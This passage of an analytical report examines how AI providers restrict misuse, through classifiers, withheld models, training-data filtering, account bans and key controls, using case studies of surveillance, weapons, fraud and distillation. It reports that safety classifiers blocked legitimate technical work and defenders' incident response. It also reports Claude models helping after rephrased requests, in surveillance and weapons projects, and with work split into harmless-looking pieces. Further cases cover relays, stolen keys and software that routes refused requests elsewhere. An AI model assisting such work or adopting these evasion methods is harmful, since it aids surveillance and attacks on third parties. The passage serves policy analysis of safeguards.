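The missing cyber training does not explain all of this difference. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that Fable 5's classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers), so some of the 42% may come from the biology tasks. Anthropic had also loosened Opus 5's cyber classifiers, and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers in the same test, so the rate depends heavily on how cautious the provider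 chooses to be.

The 42% still indicates how much a cautious gate can interfere with useful work. The benchmark consists of legitimate technical work, so presumably almost every block was a false alarm. Fable 5 scored 33.7% on it and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although Anthropic considers Fable 5 the more capable model overall. Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% by itself, probably lowered Fable 5's score when it took over. In ordinary use, Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, which suggests that they affect scientists and engineers much more than other customers.

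Users may not always notice when a different model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had to search the logs of Anthropic's coding tool to find out which model had answered. Through the API, a blocked request failed unless the evaluator had set up a fallback.

A more capable model needs a stricter classifier, because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage. Suppose attackers send 1,000 requests for an exploit and the classifier misses 2% of them, so 20 reach the model. At the success rates from the Firefox test, Mythos 5 would produce about 18 working exploits, Opus 5 about 10 and Opus 4.8 about two. To limit Mythos 5 to two exploits, the classifier could miss only 0.2% of the requests. A classifier that strict would almost certainly block more harmless work.

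Anthropic let everyone use a later model, Fable 5.1, to search source code for flaws, as it had with Opus 5. It kept a wider safety margin elsewhere because the new model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign requests.

Outside testers also tried to get past Opus 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs found no successful attack in about 16 hours. Gray Swan's automated attacker also found none, with 150 attempts per task. These are good results, though a criminal group could spend far more than 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards.

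### Opus 4.7 and the restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had tried before to weaken a model's cyber skills while leaving its other skills intact. When it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The announcement did not explain the method or report how well it had worked. Bathgate, in *'We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities'*, could not remember another developer actively trying to weaken one of its own frontier models.

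The available scores don't show whether the approach worked. According to jcmunera, a personal blog, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, below Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% but still above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading competitor, at 66.3%. The blog describes the ten-point gap with Mythos Preview as intentional, but Mythos Preview was more capable in general, so it would probably have scored higher anyway.

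Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview itself to about 40 organisations. It announced the restriction a week before Opus 4.7 came out, as part of Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing, some nearly three decades old.

Withholding a model guards against every kind of misuse, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also prevents every harmless use, so a translator or a chemist could not use Mythos Preview because of what it could do to a computer network. Withholding the model did not remove the need for access controls, since an intruder with a working login at one of the 40 organisations could have used it.

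Despite the restriction, another developer's model soon showed similar ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, about three weeks after the Glasswing announcement, the institute published results for the other model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that this model completed the attack in two of ten attempts and scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The institute suggested that such skills may be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Anthropic later explained Opus 5's improvement in the same way.

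*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the leading models anyone can download perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if the chosen companies use it to repair widely used software. Anthropic always intended to release models of this class broadly once it had better safeguards, and did so in June with Fable 5. From then on, it relied on classifiers instead of withholding the model.

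### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Anthropic left practice out of the model's training but apparently did not remove the related knowledge. A stricter method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

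Their filter first looked for suspicious terms, such as names associated with pathogens. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total. In one version, the researchers deleted the rest. In another, a small classifier examined some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

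The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further) on their own material. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training could resist. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good material, since the dataset for their test cost more than $200,000 to make.

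Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly below unfiltered models on biology. Encouragingly, the method became more effective as the models grew, although all of them were tiny by current standards.

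Suppressing knowledge after training is cheaper than leaving it out, but less dependable. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no current method reliably removes knowledge from a model, and researchers can't yet certify that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden.

Filtering may not work as well for hacking as it does for biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that it can remove whole fields of science or engineering but not general tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss model in which filtering was ineffective. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two are closely intertwined. A biology filter can delete papers on dangerous viruses and leave nearly everything a programmer needs. A filter for exploits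 would have to distinguish how attackers abuse a memory error from how to avoid one, and the same page often explains both.

At least one company has tried this on a large model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a downloadable 501-billion-parameter model whose training data excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack techniques. Filtering is especially useful here because Reflection AI, like Meta with Llama, cannot gate a model that people download. But the company built Beam for coding and agentic work, so some of the missing skill may return the same way it did in Opus 5.

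An agent with a search tool can also get round a filter by looking up what was left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A published description of a software flaw might help a good programming agent in the same way, even if its training data contained no exploits.

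### Stolen accounts and locked-out defenders

Opus 5's weaker exploit skills would limit the damage from a stolen account. From the day of its release, members of Anthropic's verification programme could use a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions. A thief with a member's password would get past some of the classifiers, but the model would still be one that succeeded in 52% of the Firefox attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, and no account setting could raise its skill to that level. Leaving the capability out therefore has an advantage over a gate, though a modest one, because the weaker model still succeeds about half the time.

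The drawback is that a penetration tester who needs a difficult exploit gets the same weaker help from Opus 5 as everyone else, however good her credentials. Anthropic can accept this because it also offers Mythos 5 to approved defenders. The dangerous skill therefore still exists in Mythos 5, and Anthropic still needs identity checks and account security to control access to it.

Safeguards also block defenders, at least temporarily. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the model refused because of its cyber safeguards, so Hugging Face turned to a downloadable model. Anthropic could have lifted such a restriction for an approved customer, but it could not have restored a skill missing from the model.

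O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two methods more closely. A provider could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. Tricking the classifier from an ordinary account would then not reveal that knowledge. Someone who stole a trusted account could still get it, but the provider could see each use of the database. This would probably work better for facts, such as the properties of a virus, than for skills such as writing exploits, which a model learns largely through practice.

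### Why a provider can't filter out the ranking of CVs

There is no comparable body of dangerous material to remove for the recruitment firm's agent. If a provider deleted every text about hiring from the training data, the agent might have less information about interviews and employment law, but the recruiter's request includes the job advertisement and the forty applications. The agent therefore has everything it needs, like the filtered models that received the relevant passage.

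The provider would have to remove the model's ability to read and compare documents, and the firm could no longer rely on the agent even to schedule interviews around each applicant's stated availability.

Withholding the agent would prevent companies from using it to rank job applicants. But almost any company with employees might use it that way, so the provider would have to turn away nearly all of its business customers.

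## Misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026

A provider that is unwilling to turn away nearly all of its business customers has to monitor how they use the agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes operations that the company found through such monitoring and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

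The cases help show how configuration gates fail, but not how often. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and describes them as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. They leave out misuse that Anthropic never noticed and people who gave up at an identity check. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya on Anthropic's earlier threat reports, adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that the most capable attackers may deliberately use others.

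Anthropic also has commercial reasons to publish such a report. The Chinese AI companies it accuses of distillation are its competitors, and the cases support its argument for verified access. But Anthropic admits several times that its safeguards failed, which makes the report more credible than a list of successes would be.

It describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, which is the closest it comes to giving a rate. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science by people who weren't supposed to have access to Claude at all.

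### The consultant in Mali

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and write a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and produces a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Anthropic mentions no false name, stolen card or disguised location, so this seems to have been a real customer using an ordinary subscription for something the usage policy forbids.

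Much of this work resembles ordinary data engineering. A phone company also stores call records, matches them to customers and searches them for signs of fraud. An identity check at sign-up would have correctly identified the user as a consultant who writes software. A feature flag could have turned off coding, but programmers subscribe to Claude largely for coding.

In a more revealing request, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers, although Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records. A safeguard classifier could look for changes like this, but the request alone might be innocent, since programmers often switch off an authorisation check while testing. A reviewer who saw it together with the 25 million SIM cards and the name of the intelligence service would have had little doubt. Account review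 was therefore the checkpoint most likely to identify this use, if the reviewer looked at the whole project.

Anthropic doesn't report how long the consultant worked or what exposed the project. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform kept working because it was already running on local computers with a different model. This is a particular problem with agents that write software. A ban stops a firm from using the agent to rank job applicants, but not from running a ranking program it has already built with the agent.

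### The religious-affairs office in China

A group of accounts that Anthropic links to the Chinese government used Claude to compile files on religious figures and groups across Asia, including Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and members of Falun Gong. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

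Claude translated, summarised and formatted material from several languages, much of it from social media, as a newspaper, a university department or a company that monitors the press might ask it to do. But each of the office's templates had a heading for a target's scandals and another for exploitable leverage, and Claude's instructions were to adopt "China's standpoint". The users also collected floor plans of religious venues, and one told Claude that they worked as an information security officer for the Chinese state.

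Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the region check should have stopped this office before its first request. The check failed, and Anthropic had to rely on what the users wrote. A similar office in a permitted country would have passed the check legitimately, and only the content of its requests would have distinguished it from a research institute. A more careful office could have called the heading "background" and not mentioned its employer.

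Some content checks worked for a while. In a related case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic says that in another of these cases Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

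### Weapons software

Anthropic's policy bans everyone from developing weapons, whatever purpose they declare. The four groups that Anthropic caught designing weapons or weapons software therefore had to hide either their purpose or their identity.

The clearest case of an account changing purpose involves a group in Russia, probably freelance programmers. They opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and began work on a swarm of armed drones in mid-May. They used eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them only for ordinary freelance jobs. If Anthropic had asked at sign-up what the accounts were for, "freelance programming" would have been an accurate answer.

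They too should have failed the region check, but they routed their traffic through rented servers elsewhere, so only the content of that traffic could reveal the project. Much drone software is the same whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb, but this software had "person" among its target classes and could order a detonation without human approval. A classifier can recognise these features much more easily than a hiring decision, because few civilian programs contain anything similar.

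A group in northern Yemen was harder to identify because it hid what its software was for. It adapted an open-source autopilot to run on the kind of computer found in a phone, as hobbyists also do, and used it to steer a rocket. It spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. It had also built simulation software that works without Claude, so it could continue some of its work after the ban.

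One user in China claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting documents for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. Another built software that simulated radar and jamming and ranked an opponent's air defences in the order to attack them. The simulation code might have passed for academic research until the user changed the default scenario, partway through, to 12 targets in Taiwan.

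Anthropic has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. These should help with uses defined by a capability, such as guiding a missile. They will probably help less with someone like the Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and prepare tenders, partly for Russian defence customers. The manager claimed that some magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields) were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic says the case was difficult because each request seemed "individually mundane".

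### When the whole account matters more than any request

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users could talk to. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to continue the conversations. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app. No single exchange revealed the payments or the deception, and Claude stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Someone reviewing the whole account could have noticed thousands of personas with instructions never to admit to being automated, but a classifier reading one message could not have.

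Outsiders gave Anthropic information about two customers that it could not easily have learned from its own logs. In Kenya, one user had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public support for a government minister. The user ran the same process for shops and brands, changing only the subject and the people deceived. Anthropic investigated after a tip from OpenAI, which had found related activity on its own platform. Another tip, from a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa, exposed an account that produced material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

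An Iranian user's activity was close to a test of the decomposition problem. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the same work into small web-development jobs that were each harmless alone. The user had also spread the work across free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations, which would make it harder for a reviewer to connect the jobs.

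Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, apparently for mostly medical purposes, and Anthropic's biology classifier allowed nearly all of this work. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess experts' work on new molecules. It eventually banned the researchers for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. That restriction would not have applied to the same research in a permitted country.

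Even with more context, people found it hard to judge misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on a research plan to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. He said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution would do the work. Anthropic concludes that the safe way to offer advanced biology skills is through verified access. The company would then know more about who the researcher is, but the institution's purpose might remain unclear even to its own researchers.

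### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

The other main failure occurs when a stranger uses an honest customer's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took API keys from companies they had broken into. One suspect then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the provider's records, the requests came from a legitimate customer that had passed every check, and that customer paid for them.

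A French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. The activist switched among several keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

Anthropic now requires customers in its cyber programme to replace keys every seven days. That requirement would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the thief could steal the new key too. It would probably have done less against the activist, who kept looking for more keys that companies had accidentally published. Accepting requests only from the customer's own network would have been more effective in both cases, but it is less convenient, especially for small firms whose staff work from home.

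The thieves took these keys from customers' systems, where Anthropic controls neither the security nor the staff, and did not break into Anthropic itself. One Russian-speaking criminal manipulated an AI company's automated testing system to obtain the company's keys, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. As more customers build Claude into their products, there are more places to steal a key from.

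### Resellers and their customers

Some people who can't open an account buy access from someone who can. Anthropic describes a relay that looked like one account but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

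Account review depends on finding a pattern in one customer's behaviour. A relay's traffic mixes requests from many people, so a virologist's questions may appear between a student's essay and a programmer's bug reports, and the account's overall pattern doesn't reflect any one person's behaviour. The provider can still recognise a relay by its volume or network addresses and ban the account, but it may never learn who the virologist was.

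The chikungunya researchers used a larger service of this kind, a platform for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform routed their requests through the United States and hid their content through a service with zero data retention. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application, and the mention of a military institute in it prompted a wider investigation. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays.

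The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. The developers also built software to send any biology request that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this software because the developers described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Many honest companies also complain about such refusals from AI models, and nothing in the code would distinguish this company from them.

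People who buy discounted access to Claude may be defrauded. One group advertised such access, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. It then sold these to other resellers, whose customers used the stolen accounts to get around Anthropic's access restrictions.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Criminals resold stolen access to AI models well before this. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models to cloud customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the criminal network Storm-2139 and divides it into people who wrote the tools, supplied them or used them. The network collected customers' login details exposed on public sites, then sold access along with instructions for making forbidden images.

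In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL·E's training data and filtered users' requests, and Microsoft had added its own protections. According to the complaint, the defendants used stolen keys to get into the system and special software to get past the filters.

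Three of the unnamed users stole access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. There would have been no reason for a classifier to block them, but an access check that admitted only the rightful owner would have stopped every defendant.

A lawsuit can reach people whom an account ban cannot. Banning the account behind a stolen key mostly punishes the company that owns the account, and the thief moves on to another key. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website essential to the operation, which did not require finding or arresting anyone. Members of the network began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers this a powerful deterrent. It disrupted one group, but others have continued to sell access.

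### 151 million exchanges through false accounts

In the largest case in the September report, Anthropic says that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used such material to train Alibaba's Qwen models. None of the questions were dangerous, and many requests concerned ordinary programming. Anthropic forbids this practice because of what the customer does with the answers, which happens on the customer's own computers.

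Alibaba's operators used two large pools of false accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which the operators opened with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards and connected through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. Anthropic's figures for three of the companies can be used to estimate how busy each account was, assuming that the companies spread their requests evenly.

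| Company | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest days | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba's accounts, although a programmer using an agent can also send hundreds of requests a day. It would not have caught Moonshot's accounts, which on average sent fewer requests than many office workers do. To find such accounts, a provider has to notice what thousands of them share, such as a payment method, a network or the wording of their requests. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time.

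Moonshot also forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. These customers did not know they were using Claude. One, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic had no contract with this user and no reason to know the user existed, and the user had never seen Anthropic's rules.

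An identity check on companies would not necessarily help either. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself and used it to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the conversations for training. The shell company could presumably have produced genuine registration papers.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that three US federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. China has rejected the agencies' claims, The Next Web reports. The agencies' advisory makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, but it does not independently confirm the count of 151 million.

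### How a banned customer gets back in

These cases make it easier to judge what a ban achieves. Suppose a banned customer, in a hypothetical example, tries to open 22 new accounts, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the provider's checks. The chance that all 22 fail is 0.9^22, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one gets through, even though the checks stop nine accounts out of ten.

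| Chance that one account passes | Chance that at least one of 22 passes | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |

The number of attempts matters less than their cost. Someone can get 22 email addresses for almost nothing but would have to spend a good deal on 22 convincing passports with matching faces. A stricter check both lowers the chance of passing and makes each attempt more expensive. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so 22 attempts is a reasonable assumption even for a small operation, and more so for a company that can obtain thousands of accounts.

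The 22 attempts would not really be independent. If the provider recognises the same computer, payment card or writing style, it can reject them all for the same reason, and the applicant's overall chance stays close to what it was on the first try. But applicants learn from rejection. After a few failures they may know which details to change, so each attempt has a better chance than the one before. Linking accounts to each other is therefore at least as valuable as examining each new one more closely.

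How quickly the provider finds an account that has passed also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider takes 20 days to detect a bad account and the customer takes four days to replace it. The customer then has access for 20 days out of every 24, or 83% of the time. If the provider detects the account in two days, that falls to 33%. Bans can interrupt a long project even if they never end it, but they hardly affect a thief who needs access for only one afternoon.

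Identity checks are also open to attack. The criminal who stole keys from the AI company's testing system ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and got past those sites' identity checks. In a separate scheme, victims completed a genuine check on what they thought was a real site, and the criminal took over the approved session. Anthropic can require identity documents when it suspects resale or a forbidden location, and it bans accounts that fail to provide them. This stops people who have no documents, but not someone who has tricked a real person into showing theirs.

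### Open models as the alternative

A customer who can't regain access to Claude may be able to carry on with another, somewhat worse model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports Klein's observation that some users moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused too much friction. The Chinese user with the air-defence software was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

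How much worse a freely available model is than a leading closed one depends on the task. In an independent evaluation described in Lawfare, Kimi 2.5, a freely available Chinese model, was competitive with the leading closed models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Writing a dossier or a batch of political posts takes much less skill than either, so bans probably protect least against those uses.

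In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, warned that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning came 21 months after Microsoft named the sellers in its lawsuit, so the seizure of one website did not end the trade.

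The hacking software's developers had designed it for red teams, but attackers were now using it without permission. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, since the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. For now, a company that fixes its own systems is probably better protected than one that relies on AI providers to keep out every attacker.

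### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Anthropic says that all but one case of misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are cheaper or less capable than Fable and Mythos-class models. The exception was a distillation case, probably the one in which Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills. Anthropic's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, and said they did so because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

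That is direct evidence that stricter safeguards can change an attacker's behaviour, and the biology cases provide more. A researcher who planned to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that, as a result, the help was mostly clerical.

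For Mythos models, restricted access may explain more than safeguards do. About 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview when it appeared in April, and most of the people in the report had no realistic way to join them. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Access controls appear to work much better when a provider has a few dozen known customers than when it has millions.

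Fable 5 reached the public only in June, so people could have misused it for less than three of the nine months covered. Investigations also take time. But Opus 5, released several weeks later on 24 July, appears in the report because of the orthopoxvirus application, so Fable 5's short time on the market cannot be the whole explanation. Its price, twice that of Opus 5, may also have contributed, though it would not deter someone using a stolen key.

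Some misuse of Fable may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of traffic on its Mythos-class models, which should make misuse easier to find there than on a service that stores nothing. But The Next Web mentions a White House claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable, while Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. If the White House is right and Zhipu is the exception, Anthropic's summary leaves out at least one case.

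Restricted access is the most convincing explanation for the result for Mythos, and stronger safeguards probably explain part of the result for Fable. But in the cases where Anthropic describes what happened next, the safeguards did not end the work, because Zhipu and the bird-flu researcher both moved to weaker models that Anthropic still offered. Even with better safeguards on Fable, Anthropic therefore has to decide what to do about its older models. It could guard them more strictly, which would cause more false alarms for honest users, or stop selling them.

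## Government customers: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic at the Pentagon

Most of the people Anthropic caught had hidden who they were or what they were doing. A government usually buys under its own name, so the provider knows who the customer is. But a government can keep its work secret by law and punish a provider that refuses it. Two disputes tested use restrictions on government customers. One was over Microsoft's cloud services in Israel and the other over Claude at the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

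### "A million calls an hour"

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* presents the joint investigation, which drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

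Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store far more, and in late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss using Azure. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customised area of the cloud that it could use from its own bases. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to the unit.

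Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli army said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, but that statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But storing audio files is an ordinary task, like reading CVs, and it becomes mass surveillance only because of whose calls the files record and how someone obtained them.

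### What Microsoft could have known

Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli Ministry of Defense once before. Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limitation explains why it missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers.

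Customer privacy explains more, but perhaps not everything. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and nobody involved opened the ministry's files. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, so it may have lacked a specific allegation as much as access to the files. Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting that drew on information Microsoft could not access.

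According to Arab News, which cites the Guardian, Microsoft based its first review on assurances from employees in Israel, and senior executives later worried that these employees had hidden key details. One Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies having known about the surveillance and says it worked with the unit on cybersecurity. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the office's work with the ministry.

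An AI agent's provider could be in a similar position if it has promised not to read a customer's data. It could still see from its billing records that an intelligence agency was transcribing an enormous amount of speech. That would be a good reason to ask the agency whose speech it was, though it would not prove a violation.

### Services disabled after the data had moved

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the subscriptions and services used by a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He named neither the unit nor the products. The digital rights group EFF complained in May 2026 that Microsoft still had not explained which services it had suspended. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account, repeats the general description. Other services continued, including cybersecurity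 work and licences for Office and Windows.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprinted Guardian report, says the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision about six weeks after the article. The collection may have been as large as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

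Lawfare treats the case as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Microsoft had such a switch, but the unit seems to have moved its data because of the publicity, before Microsoft used it. The switch may also have been easy to avoid. Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, a reprinted AP story, reports that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them.

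Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. Overseeing clearances makes sense because an employee with a foreign clearance may learn things they cannot tell headquarters. These measures could help Microsoft hear about a violation sooner, but they would not let it see what a customer stores.

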